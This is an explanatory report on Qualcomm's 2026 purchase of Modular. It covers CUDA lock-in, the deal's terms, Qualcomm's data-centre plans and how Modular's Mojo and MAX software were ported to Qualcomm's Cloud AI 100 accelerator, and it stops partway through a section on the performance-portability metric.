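# Qualcomm's purchase of Modular and the future of AI software that runs on any chip

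## CUDA lock-in and why Qualcomm bought Modular

In July 2026 Qualcomm bought Modular, a start-up of roughly 150 people whose software runs AI models on chips from several competing makers. Qualcomm is an American company that supplies the processors and modems in a large share of the world's mobile phones. It paid mostly in its own shares, worth about $3.1 billion on the day the purchase closed.

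Modular sells an alternative to CUDA, the proprietary platform for programming chips from Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI hardware. CUDA runs only on Nvidia's chips, so customers who have built software on it have to rewrite some of their software, retune it and test it again to switch to another supplier's chips. The industry calls this lock-in, and Qualcomm, which wants to sell AI chips to data centres, needs a way for customers to overcome it.

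### Chips, kernels and CUDA

A chatbot's underlying model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and instructions for combining them with the user's input. Most of this work is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two matrices, each with 4,096 rows and columns, produces about 16.8 million results. Each result is a sum of 4,096 products, so the whole calculation takes roughly 137 billion multiplications and additions. No result depends on any other, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can compute many at once. Chips designed for this heavy arithmetic are called accelerators. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind, because drawing a picture also means doing the same calculation for many points at once. Google's TPUs and the neural processing units (NPUs) in phones are accelerators too.

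Developers use these chips for training, which means repeatedly adjusting a model's weights until it performs well, and for inference, which means running the finished model to produce answers. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read through the weights again for each token. A model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. If the chip's memory delivers 3.2 terabytes a second, reading the weights once takes 5 milliseconds, so a single user cannot get more than 200 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Operators partly make up for this limit by using each reading to serve many users. Still, a good deal of the competition over inference chips concerns memory and the electricity used to move data out of it.

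A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. Programmers write it in a language that gives them close control of the chip, and a compiler translates it into the chip's instructions. A good matrix kernel splits the matrices into tiles that fit in the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units, and schedules the tiles so that the units rarely wait for data. The best tile size depends on how large that memory is and how many units share it, so a kernel that is excellent on one chip can be mediocre on another, even if it runs correctly on both.

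CUDA, which is about twenty years old, covers this whole chain for Nvidia's GPUs. Its base is a language for writing kernels, in effect C++ with additions, and a compiler that turns it into code for Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia's engineers have built libraries of tuned kernels on top of these, such as cuBLAS for matrix algebra, cuDNN for standard neural network operations and NCCL for passing data among many GPUs. Nvidia also supplies debuggers, and profilers that show where a program spends its time. Two decades of engineers have learned their trade on CUDA and produced courses, worked examples and answers to most beginners' questions. Nvidia doesn't own these skills and materials, but a rival still has to make up for lacking them.

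Most people who build AI products write Python using a framework such as PyTorch and never work directly with the layers below it. The framework calls Nvidia's libraries for them, so they can easily depend on CUDA without writing any CUDA code.

### Moving one model off Nvidia

Suppose a firm with a few hundred employees uses an openly available model, running on rented Nvidia GPUs, to answer customers' questions. Another chipmaker offers hardware that would do the same work for 30 per cent less, and the firm asks its engineers what switching would involve.

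The weights move at once because they are a file of numbers. The Python code moves nearly as easily if the new chipmaker has written a PyTorch backend, the part of the framework that produces and runs code for one kind of chip. A model that uses only standard operations may be running on the new hardware very soon. Cristiano Amon, Qualcomm's chief executive, claims it takes about a day to get new models running on his company's accelerators, in the transcript that Qualcomm (2026) published of its investor day in New York on 24 June.

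After that the work gets slower. Two years ago an engineer who has since left the firm wrote a few CUDA kernels to keep the model's record of each conversation in compressed form, and the new chip's compiler can't compile them. The serving software, which queues users' requests and feeds them to the model, calls Nvidia's libraries in dozens of places. The new chip's maker has equivalents for most of these calls, but the firm finds the missing ones one at a time. The promised 30 per cent also assumed that the new chip would run close to its rated performance, and the first working version may fall far short of it. Finding out why requires a profiler that nobody at the firm has used.

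Outsiders tend to forget that moving to a new chip requires testing. Computers round, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In the common 16-bit format, representable numbers just above 2,048 are two apart, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 changes nothing. Adding the two ones together first gives 2,050. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which shrinks the effect without removing it. Since the new chip adds in a different order, its outputs differ slightly from the old chip's, and occasionally the difference changes which word the model produces. This is nearly always harmless, but the firm can't know that until it has rerun every test it relies on, and an insurer probably relies on many.

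A firm that switches chips recovers the cost of moving after F / (s × B) months, where F is that cost, B is the monthly bill for chips and s is the fraction of the bill the new chips save. Suppose the engineers' time and the testing cost $1 million, and the bill is $200,000 a month. At a saving of 30 per cent, the firm waits almost 17 months. By then it will probably have changed its model and may want newer chips as well, so it will have to redo some of the work. A company with a bill of $200 million a month could spend $100 million on the move and, at the same saving, recover it in under two months.

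The figures are invented, but their proportions partly explain who has left Nvidia and who has stayed. Google designs its own accelerators and writes the software for them. Amon told investors that if Nvidia were the only option for inference, nothing else would be shipping, and he pointed to Google's TPUs. The TPU supports his point for companies that can spread the cost of a software stack over an enormous bill, but it is weaker evidence about the insurance firm.

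The language is probably the layer of CUDA that holds customers least, because an able engineer can rewrite a handful of kernels. The tuned libraries, and the habits and tests built around them, are much harder to leave because the tuning and testing must be repeated for each new model and each new generation of chips. A company with a new accelerator also has to supply its own versions of the libraries before most customers will even try the chip. *Qualcomm Acquires Modular for its Hardware-Agnostic AI Software Layer*, from NAND Research, an analyst firm that also advises technology companies, goes further and claims that challenges to Nvidia on silicon alone have repeatedly failed because software was the real constraint. Google's chips are not much of a counterexample, since Google supplied its own software and was its own first customer.

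CUDA lock-in is weaker for inference than for training, as Amon and NAND Research both point out. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, and one faulty kernel can spoil it. Inference needs fewer kinds of operation, and a cautious firm can send a tenth of its traffic to the new chips and compare the answers. Inference is therefore a sensible starting point for anyone selling software that frees customers from CUDA, and it is where Modular started.

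### Modular before the sale

Chris Lattner and Tim Davis founded Modular in 2022. Lattner was one of the best-known compiler engineers. He had created Apple's programming language Swift and LLVM, a set of compiler components that much of the industry uses, including Nvidia in its CUDA compiler. He had also led software for Tesla's Autopilot and worked on software for Google's TPU. Davis spent six years at Google Brain, the company's AI research group, building software for data centres and mobile devices.

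Their company makes a portable layer, which is software between models and chips that lets the same code run on several makers' hardware. Its main parts are Mojo, a language for writing kernels, and MAX, a framework that runs and serves models using kernels written in Mojo. Modular Cloud is a service built on both. Davis told Qualcomm's investors that together they were a portable alternative to Nvidia's software, and he matched each piece to its Nvidia counterpart. In the example of the imaginary firm above, Modular offers to pay most of F once for all its customers.

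According to the University of Georgia's *Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion*, Modular raised $250 million at a $1.6 billion valuation nine months before the sale, which places the round in September 2025. Amon said at the investor day that Qualcomm's "journey" with Modular had lasted more than a year and that Lattner and his team had needed a lot of persuading. If so, the two companies were already in contact when Modular raised that money.

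### The terms

News of the deal leaked on 23 June 2026, when Bloomberg Law's *Qualcomm Is Said to Near Deal for AI Software Firm Modular* (2026) reported a price of about $4 billion. The companies confirmed the deal the next day, when Qualcomm held its investor meeting. The main term was up to 19.2 million new Qualcomm shares for Modular's owners, according to Manufacturing Dive, which cited Qualcomm's securities filing. ANI's *Qualcomm Acquires AI Software Firm Modular for $4B* (2026) valued these shares at $3.9 billion, based on the previous day's closing price. That is nearly two and a half times Modular's September 2025 valuation. The sum included $300 million for Modular's employees, according to the University of Georgia.

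The companies expected the purchase to close in the second half of the year, and it closed in less than five weeks. The closing date was 28 July, according to the quarterly report that Qualcomm (2026) filed for the period to 28 June, though many accounts give 29 July, when Qualcomm (2026) announced the closing. The report also says that Qualcomm issued 18 million shares and valued the transaction at about $3.1 billion, using the share price on 28 July. These final figures are lower than the ones in the headlines.

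The fall in Qualcomm's share price explains most of the missing $800 million. The June figures imply a price of about $204 a share, which would have made 18 million shares worth almost $3.7 billion. By closing day the price had fallen to about $172. Qualcomm had announced the purchase price as a number of shares, so the fall reduced the value of what Modular's owners received. The share count is consistent with other filings. Qualcomm later registered up to 17.8 million of the shares for resale, according to Newsquawk's *Qualcomm (QCOM) selling stockholders may resell up to 17.8mln shares*. This is a routine step that allows the new holders to sell but does not oblige them to. Qualcomm's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), lists 1,070 million shares outstanding on 2 November, so the purchase diluted the other shareholders by about 1.7 per cent.

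About 4 million of the 18 million shares Qualcomm handed over, more than a fifth, went to "certain executives" who must stay for four years, until July 2030, to keep them. Those shares are worth about $700 million, and accounting rules treat part of that sum as pay for future work and only the rest as purchase price.

Qualcomm had made a similar arrangement in December 2025, when it bought Alphawave, a maker of high-speed connections for data centres, for $2.3 billion. The quarterly report also breaks down that price, and $2.2 billion of it is goodwill, the amount left after subtracting the value of identifiable assets. Qualcomm attributes this goodwill mainly to Alphawave's workforce. It had not yet had time to break down the price of Modular. A similar result would not be surprising, because Modular has only 150 people and has published much of its code, so it has little else as valuable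 as the people who wrote that code.

Lattner became Qualcomm's executive vice president of advanced AI software and platforms, a broader job than running Modular. Davis took over running Modular as senior vice president and general manager, according to a notice on Modular's forum. Qualcomm said that Mojo, MAX and Modular Cloud would continue as products under their own names, and that Modular would remain committed to supporting hardware from many makers.

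### What Qualcomm wants from Modular

Qualcomm's main business is shrinking. Its revenue from phone chips fell 26 per cent in the quarter to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026). For the full fiscal year, *高通第四季度营收同比下降8%，汽车业务营收增89%首破20亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts phone chip revenue at $24.1 billion, down 13 per cent but still more than half of the company's $43.1 billion total. Revenue from car chips grew 52 per cent, but from too small a base to make up the difference.

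Data centres are supposed to fill the gap. In its investor-day slides, Qualcomm (2026) expected $0.3 billion of data-centre revenue in fiscal 2026 and set targets of $5 billion for fiscal 2027 and more than $15 billion for fiscal 2029 (its fiscal years end in September). It also raised its 2029 target for everything other than phones and licensing from $22 billion to $40 billion. The target for cars rose by $2 billion and the one for other connected devices hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase comes from data centres, a business that barely existed when Qualcomm announced the new target.

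The data-centre products carry the brand name Dragonfly, and they arrive in stages.

| Product | What it is | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity chips | Links between chips and between racks, from Alphawave | Already on sale |
| Custom silicon | Chips that Qualcomm helps large cloud companies to design and make | Revenue from late 2026 |
| AI200 | Accelerator | 2026 |
| AI250 | Accelerator placed directly beneath its memory | Mid-2027 |
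| C1000 | General-purpose server processors | Mid-2028 |
| AI300 | Successor to the AI250, with newer networking | 2028 |

The AI200 date comes from Parameter's *Qualcomm QCOM Stock Fourth Quarter Results Top Estimates as AI Push Accelerates*, and the other dates come from the investor day. Qualcomm's slides show accelerator revenue starting to climb only in the second half of fiscal 2027, about when the AI250 is due.

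The AI250 is the ambitious one. In an ordinary GPU, the memory sits beside the processor, and data travels between them over thousands of fine wires. Qualcomm puts the processor under the memory stack, so data travels only a short distance up or down. Tony Pialis, who founded Alphawave and now runs Qualcomm's data-centre division, claimed six times the memory bandwidth per watt of conventional designs. In the earlier example, six times the bandwidth would raise the ceiling for a single user from 200 tokens a second to 1,200. No customer can check his claim before 2027, but the design does at least address the real bottleneck, which is memory bandwidth.

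An unusual chip makes the software problem worse, since kernels tuned for a GPU's memory will suit the AI250 badly and somebody has to write and tune new ones. Pialis told investors that the industry's three bottlenecks were memory, software and connectivity, and that Modular was there to help with software. In Modular's (2026) announcement, the companies promised "optimal day-zero performance" on new Qualcomm hardware, meaning kernels that are fast on the day a chip goes on sale.

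Joshua Buchalter, an analyst at the bank TD Cowen, asked about this at the investor day. He said others had entered the market with good chips but had been held back by their software. Amon replied that Qualcomm already had software that ran current models, built on open tools that the rest of the industry also uses, and would continue with it. Modular was for doing "something much better", a modern platform for Qualcomm and everybody else. So by Amon's account, the company could have sold accelerators without Modular. He hoped to gain a position like Google's with Android, the phone operating system that Google gives away to competing manufacturers. He spoke of an "Android moment", and then of perhaps a Linux one.

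The break-even sum gives one reason for a chipmaker to pay for software that also runs on its rivals' chips. A firm that has moved its model to MAX while still renting Nvidia's GPUs has already paid most of F, so it can choose its next chips on price and speed. That gives Qualcomm a chance it would not have had before. The plan's weakness is that AMD, the second-largest maker of AI GPUs, gets the same chance, as does every other chipmaker that Modular supports. Qualcomm gains only if its chips win enough of the sales that its software opens to competition, and it could be tempted to tilt that competition in its own favor.

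The nearer targets hardly depend on Modular. Akash Palkhiwala, Qualcomm's finance chief, said that custom silicon would make up by far the largest part of the $5 billion for fiscal 2027, with two very large cloud companies each spending more than $1 billion. He said accelerators would contribute only towards the end of the year. Cloud companies of that size generally have their own compiler teams. Server processors run ordinary software, so they don't need Modular either. Modular matters for the accelerators, where Qualcomm sees its largest market ($680 billion by 2029, on its own estimate) and has the least to show so far.

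The named customers are consistent with this. HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, has signed up for accelerators, and Meta for server processors. Pialis introduced a recorded message from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, by saying it would explain how Microsoft would deploy the new memory design in its Azure data centres. Nadella praised the design and said he looked forward to building on it together, but he did not mention an order or a date. On 8 September Qualcomm added a collaboration with Amazon on several generations of AI data-centre products. Amazon designs its own accelerators and has its own compiler for them, so the agreement is better evidence of Qualcomm's skill in making chips than of demand for Modular's software.

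Qualcomm may also have wanted to buy Tenstorrent, a start-up that designs AI accelerators. Press reports in June described talks between the two companies. TMGM's *Qualcomm Nears Acquisition of AI Chip Startup Modular Inc*, a broker's summary, gave a price of $8 billion to $10 billion, while NAND Research called the reports unconfirmed. Qualcomm's July quarterly report lists acquisitions of Alphawave, Modular and seven smaller businesses that together cost $1.1 billion, but no agreement with Tenstorrent.

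Qualcomm (2026) put the completed purchase of Modular among the headlines of its July results, calling it "an open software foundation" for AI. By November its emphasis had shifted to growth outside phones. Qualcomm kept its target of $5 billion for data centres in fiscal 2027, and it expects revenue from products other than phones to grow by 60 per cent that year, according to Telecompaper's *Qualcomm Q4 revenues fall 8% as shift away from smartphones takes time*. Qualcomm doesn't report Modular's revenue separately. It reports on its chip and licensing divisions, and leaves its data-centre business and some government work outside both. Subtracting the two divisions' revenue from the adjusted total of $10.44 billion that 凤凰网 gives for the September quarter leaves about $123 million. The same remainder was $165 million in the June quarter, before Modular joined. Modular's sales are probably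 included in this remainder, and if so, they are very small compared with its purchase price of $3.1 billion.

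## How one program can run on different chips

A software company that calls its product portable may be claiming any of three things. The weakest claim is that a program runs on a second chip and gives correct answers there, which a developer can achieve by writing the program twice. A stronger claim is that the same source code works on both chips, so a fix made once reaches users of both. The strongest is that this code also runs close to the attainable speed of each chip, which engineers call performance portability. Modular makes all three claims for Mojo and MAX. Benchmarks can test the claim about speed across different makers' chips. For the other two, the best evidence is the code Modular's engineers had to write when they moved their software to an unfamiliar chip.

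A program that runs on one chip can be hard to get running at all on another from the same maker. The blog Light of Baldr describes an attempt to use MAX to serve Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on Nvidia's GB10, a chip for small desktop machines. The answers were correct as long as the model always picked the most likely next token, but most chatbots pick with some randomness. The kernel for random picking crashed because it needed more registers or threads than the GB10 allows. The blogger could only report the bug to Modular and leave the randomness off.

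### From a Python model to a chip's instructions

Developers write a model for MAX in Python, much as they would in PyTorch, as a series of operations on tensors, which are lists or grids of numbers. An example in Modular's *MAX v26.1* puts the numbers 1, −2, 3, −4 and 5 in a tensor and applies ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, to get 1, 0, 3, 0 and 5. Neither of the example's two lines of code specifies a chip. The code for a whole language model is longer but has the same form, and the developer selects the accelerator in a single line near the end.

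MAX's graph compiler then plans how to run the whole series of operations. Much of its value comes from fusion, which merges neighbouring operations into one kernel. Suppose a model adds a constant to each of a million numbers and then applies ReLU. With two kernels, the chip reads a million numbers from memory, writes a million sums, reads those sums back and writes a million results. A fused kernel only reads the original numbers and writes the final results, which halves the memory traffic and saves the time needed to start a second kernel. Fusion helps on almost any chip, so Modular can use much of the same planning code for all of them.

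The kernels are written in Mojo, which looks like Python but compiles to machine code. A Mojo programmer can mark parts of a program to run during compilation, and Modular's kernel authors use this to fit one source file to several chips. The target chip is already known at that stage, so the code can test for it and select a suitable tile size or even a different method. The compiler leaves the rejected alternatives out of the finished program, so they don't slow it down. Modular's release notes for August 2026, *MAX v26.5*, include a line of code that turns on a separate path wherever the chip's programming interface is Metal, Apple's counterpart to the lower layers of CUDA.

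The same release added a function for GPU threads, which run in groups that execute each instruction together. The function gives each thread a list of the others in its group that hold the same value. Nvidia's chips have an instruction for this. On AMD's chips, Modular builds the result from other instructions, and on Apple's it passes values from thread to thread. Because Modular has written a version for each maker's chips, a kernel author can now write one line that works on all three.

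Modular shares much less code across chips for the large kernels. Matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones) take up most of a language model's running time, and Modular maintains separate versions of them for Nvidia's, AMD's and Apple's chips. For one compressed number format on Nvidia's GPUs, MAX falls back on cuBLAS, Nvidia's own library, when Modular has no kernel for a matrix of the required shape. Gaps in the kernels cause failures in models whose Python code is correct. Before the August release, Nvidia's official compressed versions of its Nemotron-H model either crashed or produced only zeros on Apple's GPUs.

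Modular uses two shared compiler toolkits, LLVM and MLIR, to turn Mojo into machine instructions. LLVM has a backend for each of many processors, which translates programs from a common intermediate form into that processor's instructions. The designers of a new language therefore only have to translate it into the common form. That form is close to the machine, so a matrix multiplication becomes loops of small steps that are hard to recognise as one operation. MLIR, a younger toolkit in the same open-source project, lets compiler writers define several intermediate forms and translate between them in stages. A matrix multiplication can be a single step in one form and become loops over tiles in a later one. This lets compiler writers merge operations before they are broken into loops, and leave the details of the chip until the last stages. Mojo uses MLIR to run on CPUs, GPUs, TPUs and other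 specialised chips, according to Open Source For You, a trade publication.

A compiled kernel also needs a program to start it. An accelerator usually has its own memory, separate from that of the host, the ordinary processor that runs the Python code. The host has to reserve space on the accelerator, copy the inputs across, launch the kernel, wait for it to finish and copy the results back. Nvidia, AMD and Apple each have their own commands for these steps. Modular's DeviceContext provides one set of commands for all three. The developer names the maker's interface once, and Modular's code translates each later command into that maker's version.

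The last part of the stack is the model server, which handles users' requests. Little of its work should depend on the chip, but until the August release, the component that moves a conversation's stored record from one machine to another worked only with Nvidia's GPUs.

### A chip that is not a GPU

Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs are very similar, so running one program on both is only a mild test of portability. A harder test is Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 Ultra, a 150-watt card built for inference on language models (Qualcomm, 2023). *Modular and Qualcomm* (Reyes, Handa and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of getting Modular's software to run on the card for the first time. The card has four separate chips, each with 32 gigabytes of memory and 16 cores, and the software treats them as four devices.

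A GPU programmer writes instructions for a single thread, and the chip runs many thousands of copies, each on its own piece of the data. While some threads wait for memory, the hardware runs others. The Qualcomm chip has far fewer threads. Each core has a vector unit, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, and a matrix unit, which only multiplies matrices. The programmer uses the core's threads to keep both units supplied with data.

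Memory is the other large difference. GPUs have caches, which automatically keep recently used data close to the arithmetic units. The best GPU kernels also manage some fast memory by hand, but a simple kernel often runs at a tolerable speed without doing so. On the Cloud AI 100, the programmer has to cut the data into tiles and use a copying engine to move each tile from main memory into a small memory on the chip, ideally copying the next tile while the core works on the current one. A cache won't compensate if the programmer schedules these copies badly.

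Reyes and colleagues demonstrate the new backend by adding two lists of numbers, which is about the simplest job for an accelerator. The host code would look familiar to anyone who has used DeviceContext on a GPU. It opens a context for Qualcomm's interface, reserves three stretches of memory on the device, copies in the two lists, compiles and launches the kernel, waits for it to finish, and copies back the sums. Only the name of the interface and the launch settings are specific to this chip. The host code sets a number of cores and threads, where a GPU would need a grid of thread blocks.

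The kernel changes more. In simplified form, the two versions compare like this:

```
GPU, one thread per sum:
    i = number of this thread
    if i < n:  out[i] = a[i] + b[i]

Cloud AI 100, one share per thread:
    first, last = this thread's share of n
    for i from first up to last:  out[i] = a[i] + b[i]
```

For a million sums, the GPU version starts about a million threads, and each does one addition. If the Qualcomm version used four threads on each of 16 cores, each of the 64 threads would loop through about 16,000 additions. The arithmetic is the same, but a programmer who had written only the GPU kernel would need to write another for the Qualcomm chip.

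Modular separates the calculation from the schedule. Many operations follow a few patterns, such as doing the same thing to every element or reducing a list to one number. For these, the programmer supplies only the calculation, here a + b, and Modular's library supplies a loop that suits the chip. These kernels can use the same source code for GPUs and Qualcomm's accelerator. Imitating a GPU's threads on the Qualcomm chip would have let Reyes and colleagues keep more of the old source, but they thought it unnecessary.

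DeviceContext itself needed less change. GPU interfaces let the host run several queues of work at once, and the engineers had to adapt the commands to a single queue. Kernel inputs were more awkward to handle, because a Mojo kernel takes a list of typed values, while Qualcomm's interface requires one continuous block of memory addresses. Engineers usually solve this by adding a stage to the compiler. Mojo code can examine a kernel's list of inputs during compilation, so the engineers wrote the conversion in ordinary Mojo instead.

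The team also had a head start because the Cloud AI 100's cores belong to Qualcomm's Hexagon family, and LLVM already had a Hexagon backend. Mojo could use that backend for the vector unit almost immediately, and the team added its own connections to the matrix unit and the copying engine. For a chip without an LLVM backend, someone would first have to write one or find another way to generate the chip's instructions.

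Mojo has meanwhile become less tied to GPUs. A kernel could previously name only the kinds of memory on a fixed list based on GPUs. Since the August release, a backend can add its own kinds. Modular's example is a "scratchpad", a small memory that the programmer manages by hand. Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 has one, though the release notes don't connect the change with Qualcomm.

### Why one token at a time suits the vector unit

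The matrix unit is by far the stronger of the two at arithmetic, but Modular doesn't use it when the model generates text for a single user, because the model then does little arithmetic with each weight. Suppose a layer has a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million in all. When the model reads a 500-token prompt, it multiplies this grid by a matrix with one row per token, so it uses each weight 500 times. When it writes its answer one token at a time, the matrix has a single row, so it uses each weight only once per token.

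The matrix unit also needs its data packed in a special arrangement, which the engineers call the crouton layout. Packing handles each weight once, which adds little work if the packed weights are used 500 times. If they are used only once, packing involves about as much data handling as the multiplication itself. The matrix unit's extra arithmetic capacity would also help little when the device serves one user, because memory limits the speed. Modular therefore wrote a separate kernel that multiplies a single row on the vector unit without packing, and it switches to the matrix unit when the device serves enough users together.

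In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Modular's version guesses three tokens, so the large model works on four rows at a time instead of one. Reyes and colleagues report that four rows are enough to make the matrix unit worthwhile for the large model, while the small model stays on the vector unit. When the guesses are right, the device also produces several tokens from one reading of the large model's weights.

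A programmer who knew only GPUs would have little reason to think of any of this, and a compiler could hardly have derived it from a GPU kernel. The engineers found the best choices by measuring kernel performance on the device.

### The results for GPT-2 and Gemma 4

The team's first complete model was GPT-2, a 2019 language model that engineers like to use for such trials because it is small (124 million weights). Getting it to run took a few days. At first it was about 1.6 times slower than the PyTorch version the team used for comparison on the same card. After roughly three weeks of tuning, it was 6.7 times as fast as the PyTorch version and almost 11 times as fast as the team's first attempt.

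The large gain is probably due in large part to the model's small size. At two bytes each, GPT-2's weights take up about 250 megabytes, so the device reads them quickly, and the fixed time needed to start each kernel makes up a large share of the total. Most of the improvements that Reyes and colleagues list reduce this kind of overhead. For instance, they merged the operations of each layer and let the host prepare the next kernel without waiting for the last. A slow PyTorch version of a tiny model has a lot of such overhead to remove. The same methods should help much less with a model 250 times larger, and the result for Gemma 4 is consistent with this.

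Gemma 4 31B has 31 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 62 gigabytes, but each device has only 32 gigabytes of memory. Two devices would hold the weights but leave only 2 gigabytes for everything else, including the stored record of each conversation. Modular spread the model over all four devices, so each holds 15.5 gigabytes of weights and has about 16.5 gigabytes free.

The engineers split every layer across four devices. Where a layer contains two weight matrices in succession, they divide the first by columns, so that each device computes a quarter of the intermediate values. They divide the second by rows, so that each device can use its own quarter without needing data from the others. Each device then has a partial sum for every output, and the devices have to exchange and add these sums before the model can continue. Qualcomm's library for the exchange is fairly new.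 The host, rather than the devices, directs every exchange, which adds a delay at each layer. Reyes and colleagues were still working to reduce this delay in August.

Reyes and colleagues compared the finished model's outputs with those of a reference version, and they agreed within a set tolerance. The model then loaded in Modular's server without any changes to the server. Its speed was "on par" with the existing software for the card. That is respectable for a first large model on unfamiliar hardware, but speed alone gives a customer who already owns the card no reason to switch. Sada, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Serving LLMs in HPC Clusters*, had already tested the card with 12 open models of up to 70 billion weights before Modular's version existed. Modular's contribution is that the card now works with the same tools as an Nvidia GPU. For both GPT-2 and Gemma, Reyes and colleagues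 compare the results with the older software but give no figures in tokens per second, so outsiders can't compare them with results from other chips.

Later additions went faster. The team compressed the weights to about six bits each and halved the space for the conversation record. At six bits per weight, Gemma works out to about 24 gigabytes. In the last three weeks the team added speculative decoding and a second version of Gemma 4, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Each took a couple of days to get working and tune.

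Reyes and colleagues give two different times for the Gemma work. They write that they went from a working Mojo compiler to a live Gemma 4 server in under a quarter, and from the first Gemma kernel to the live server in under six months. Both can be true, since anything under three months is also under six. But it is odd to give the longer time for the shorter stretch of work, since nobody could write a Gemma kernel before the compiler worked. Plushcap's *Modular Blog*, a dated index of the company's posts, lists Modular's release-day announcement for Gemma 4 under 2 April 2026 and the account of the bring-up under 18 August. Unless Google supplied the model well in advance, the work took at most four and a half months.

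It is also unclear who could use the result. Reyes and colleagues write that the new software was already serving tokens in Modular Cloud. But in *ModCon 2026* (2026), a summary of its developer conference published the same day, Modular says it will bring the new accelerators into production and offer them through that service "over the coming months", so the live server was probably a demonstration, or at most a trial.

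### How much the engineers rewrote

Whenever a new accelerator comes out, developers ask how much of their software they will have to rewrite. Reyes and colleagues begin with this question and answer "none", but their description of the work shows that others did the rewriting instead.

| Part of the stack | On the Cloud AI 100 Ultra |
|---|---|
| Model definition in Python | Shared, but GPT-2 also got a special variant with merged operations |
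| Graph compiler | Shared, with custom operations added |
| Kernels for simple element-by-element operations | Shared calculation, new loops |
| Kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation | New |
| Mojo compiler | Shared, using LLVM's existing Hexagon backend, with new connections to the matrix unit and the copying engine |
| DeviceContext | Same commands, new code behind them |
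| Exchange of data between devices | Qualcomm's library, newly connected |
| Model server | Shared |

Writing the new kernels was the hard part. The team wrote the chip's first version of a method that calculates attention in tiles, which avoids writing the full table of token comparisons to main memory. Some threads fetch data while others do arithmetic, which suits a chip with separate copying, vector and matrix units. The mixture-of-experts model required two more kernels, one to choose which groups of weights each token uses and one to multiply by several groups together.

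It is therefore fair to say that a developer whose model MAX already supports, and who has written no kernels, doesn't need to rewrite any code. The imaginary firm that wanted to leave Nvidia would have to translate into Mojo the CUDA kernels that a former employee wrote to compress the record of each conversation. If the kernels fitted one of Modular's patterns, the same Mojo source might then run on both a GPU and the Qualcomm card. Otherwise the firm would need somebody who understood the card's copying engine.

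Reyes and colleagues also say that all the chips' code is in one repository and that the chips share the vast majority of it. This is plausible, and it makes maintenance easier, because a fix to the server applies to every chip at once. Outsiders have been able to check at least part of the claim since October, when Modular published the graph compiler and the CPU and GPU backends (*MAX is now source available and open to everyone*). But the amount of shared code makes the software look more portable than it is, because a language model spends most of its running time in a few large kernels, which the chips don't share.

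The stronger argument for Modular's design is that it saves more work as a company adds models. Suppose a company wants to run 50 models on four kinds of chip. If it ports each model to each chip separately, it has 200 jobs to do, and another 50 models add another 200. With a portable layer, it describes each model once and writes each heavy kernel once for each kind of chip. If the 50 models use 30 such kernels between them, that makes 50 descriptions and 120 kernels, a total of 170, which is not much less than 200. But the next 50 models will reuse most of those kernels, so the saving grows. The speed with which the team added the second Gemma model is a small example of this reuse.

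The saving depends on how often new models need new kernels, which is still fairly often. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company that is one of Modular's largest customers, designed its M3 model around a new form of attention, and Modular had to build and tune special kernels for it. Modular also claims that adding support for new accelerators, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, took less than a tenth of the usual engineering effort. The claim is hard to judge because Modular gives no staff numbers or hours and doesn't name the projects it is using for comparison. For Qualcomm's chip, Modular's team could also question the chip's engineers directly, and they worked with the team on faults in their interface as they came up.

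### Progress on the Dragonfly AI200

The Cloud AI 100 Ultra is an old product, and Qualcomm is relying on its successors. The first is the Dragonfly AI200. Qualcomm's *AI200* product page lists 768 gigabytes of memory per card and 43 terabytes per rack, which implies 56 cards in a rack. One card could hold 12 copies of Gemma 4's weights.

The AI200 should also make models easier to move, because it handles bfloat16 directly, along with an 8-bit format. Developers now mostly train models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that covers a very wide range with little precision. The Cloud AI 100 work used the older 16-bit format, which is more precise but can't represent anything above 65,504, so a model trained in bfloat16 may produce values too large for it. In August Modular added support for the older format to its shared Gemma 4 code and kept two parts of the calculation in 32-bit numbers.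 The release notes don't mention Qualcomm here either, but the Cloud AI 100 would have needed a similar change.

At its August conference, Modular listed Dragonfly among the hardware that its platform "now supports". The same day, Reyes and colleagues reported that the Mojo compiler worked on the AI200 and that GPT-2 ran on it, but that the team was still testing and tuning the rest.

On 17 November Qualcomm announced that selected customers could try the AI200 with their own models at Cirrascale, an American cloud company. In the announcement Qualcomm mentioned software optimised for inference, its own management tools and support for "leading AI frameworks", but did not name Modular, MAX or Mojo. Amon had told investors in June that Qualcomm would keep its existing software, so the customers at Cirrascale may well be using that. GPT-2 is probably still the largest model that Modular has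 publicly reported running on the AI200. Plushcap's index, which runs to 4 November, lists no Modular post after August with Dragonfly in its title.

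## How much speed survives a change of chip

The imaginary firm that hoped to save 30 per cent by leaving Nvidia would save nothing if its software reached only 70 per cent of the promised speed on the new chip. A portable software layer therefore has to keep programs fast as well as correct.

Engineers used the term "performance portability" loosely until three researchers at Intel proposed an exact definition. Pennycook, Sewall and Lee (2016), in *A Metric for Performance Portability*, start from a program's efficiency on each platform, meaning a chip together with its operating system and compilers. Efficiency is the speed the program achieves on a given problem, divided by a reference speed for that problem. Performance portability (PP) is the harmonic mean of the efficiencies e1 to en on a chosen set of n platforms:

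```
PP = n / (1/e1 + 1/e2 + ... + 1/en)   if the program works on all n platforms
PP = 0                                if it fails on any of them
```

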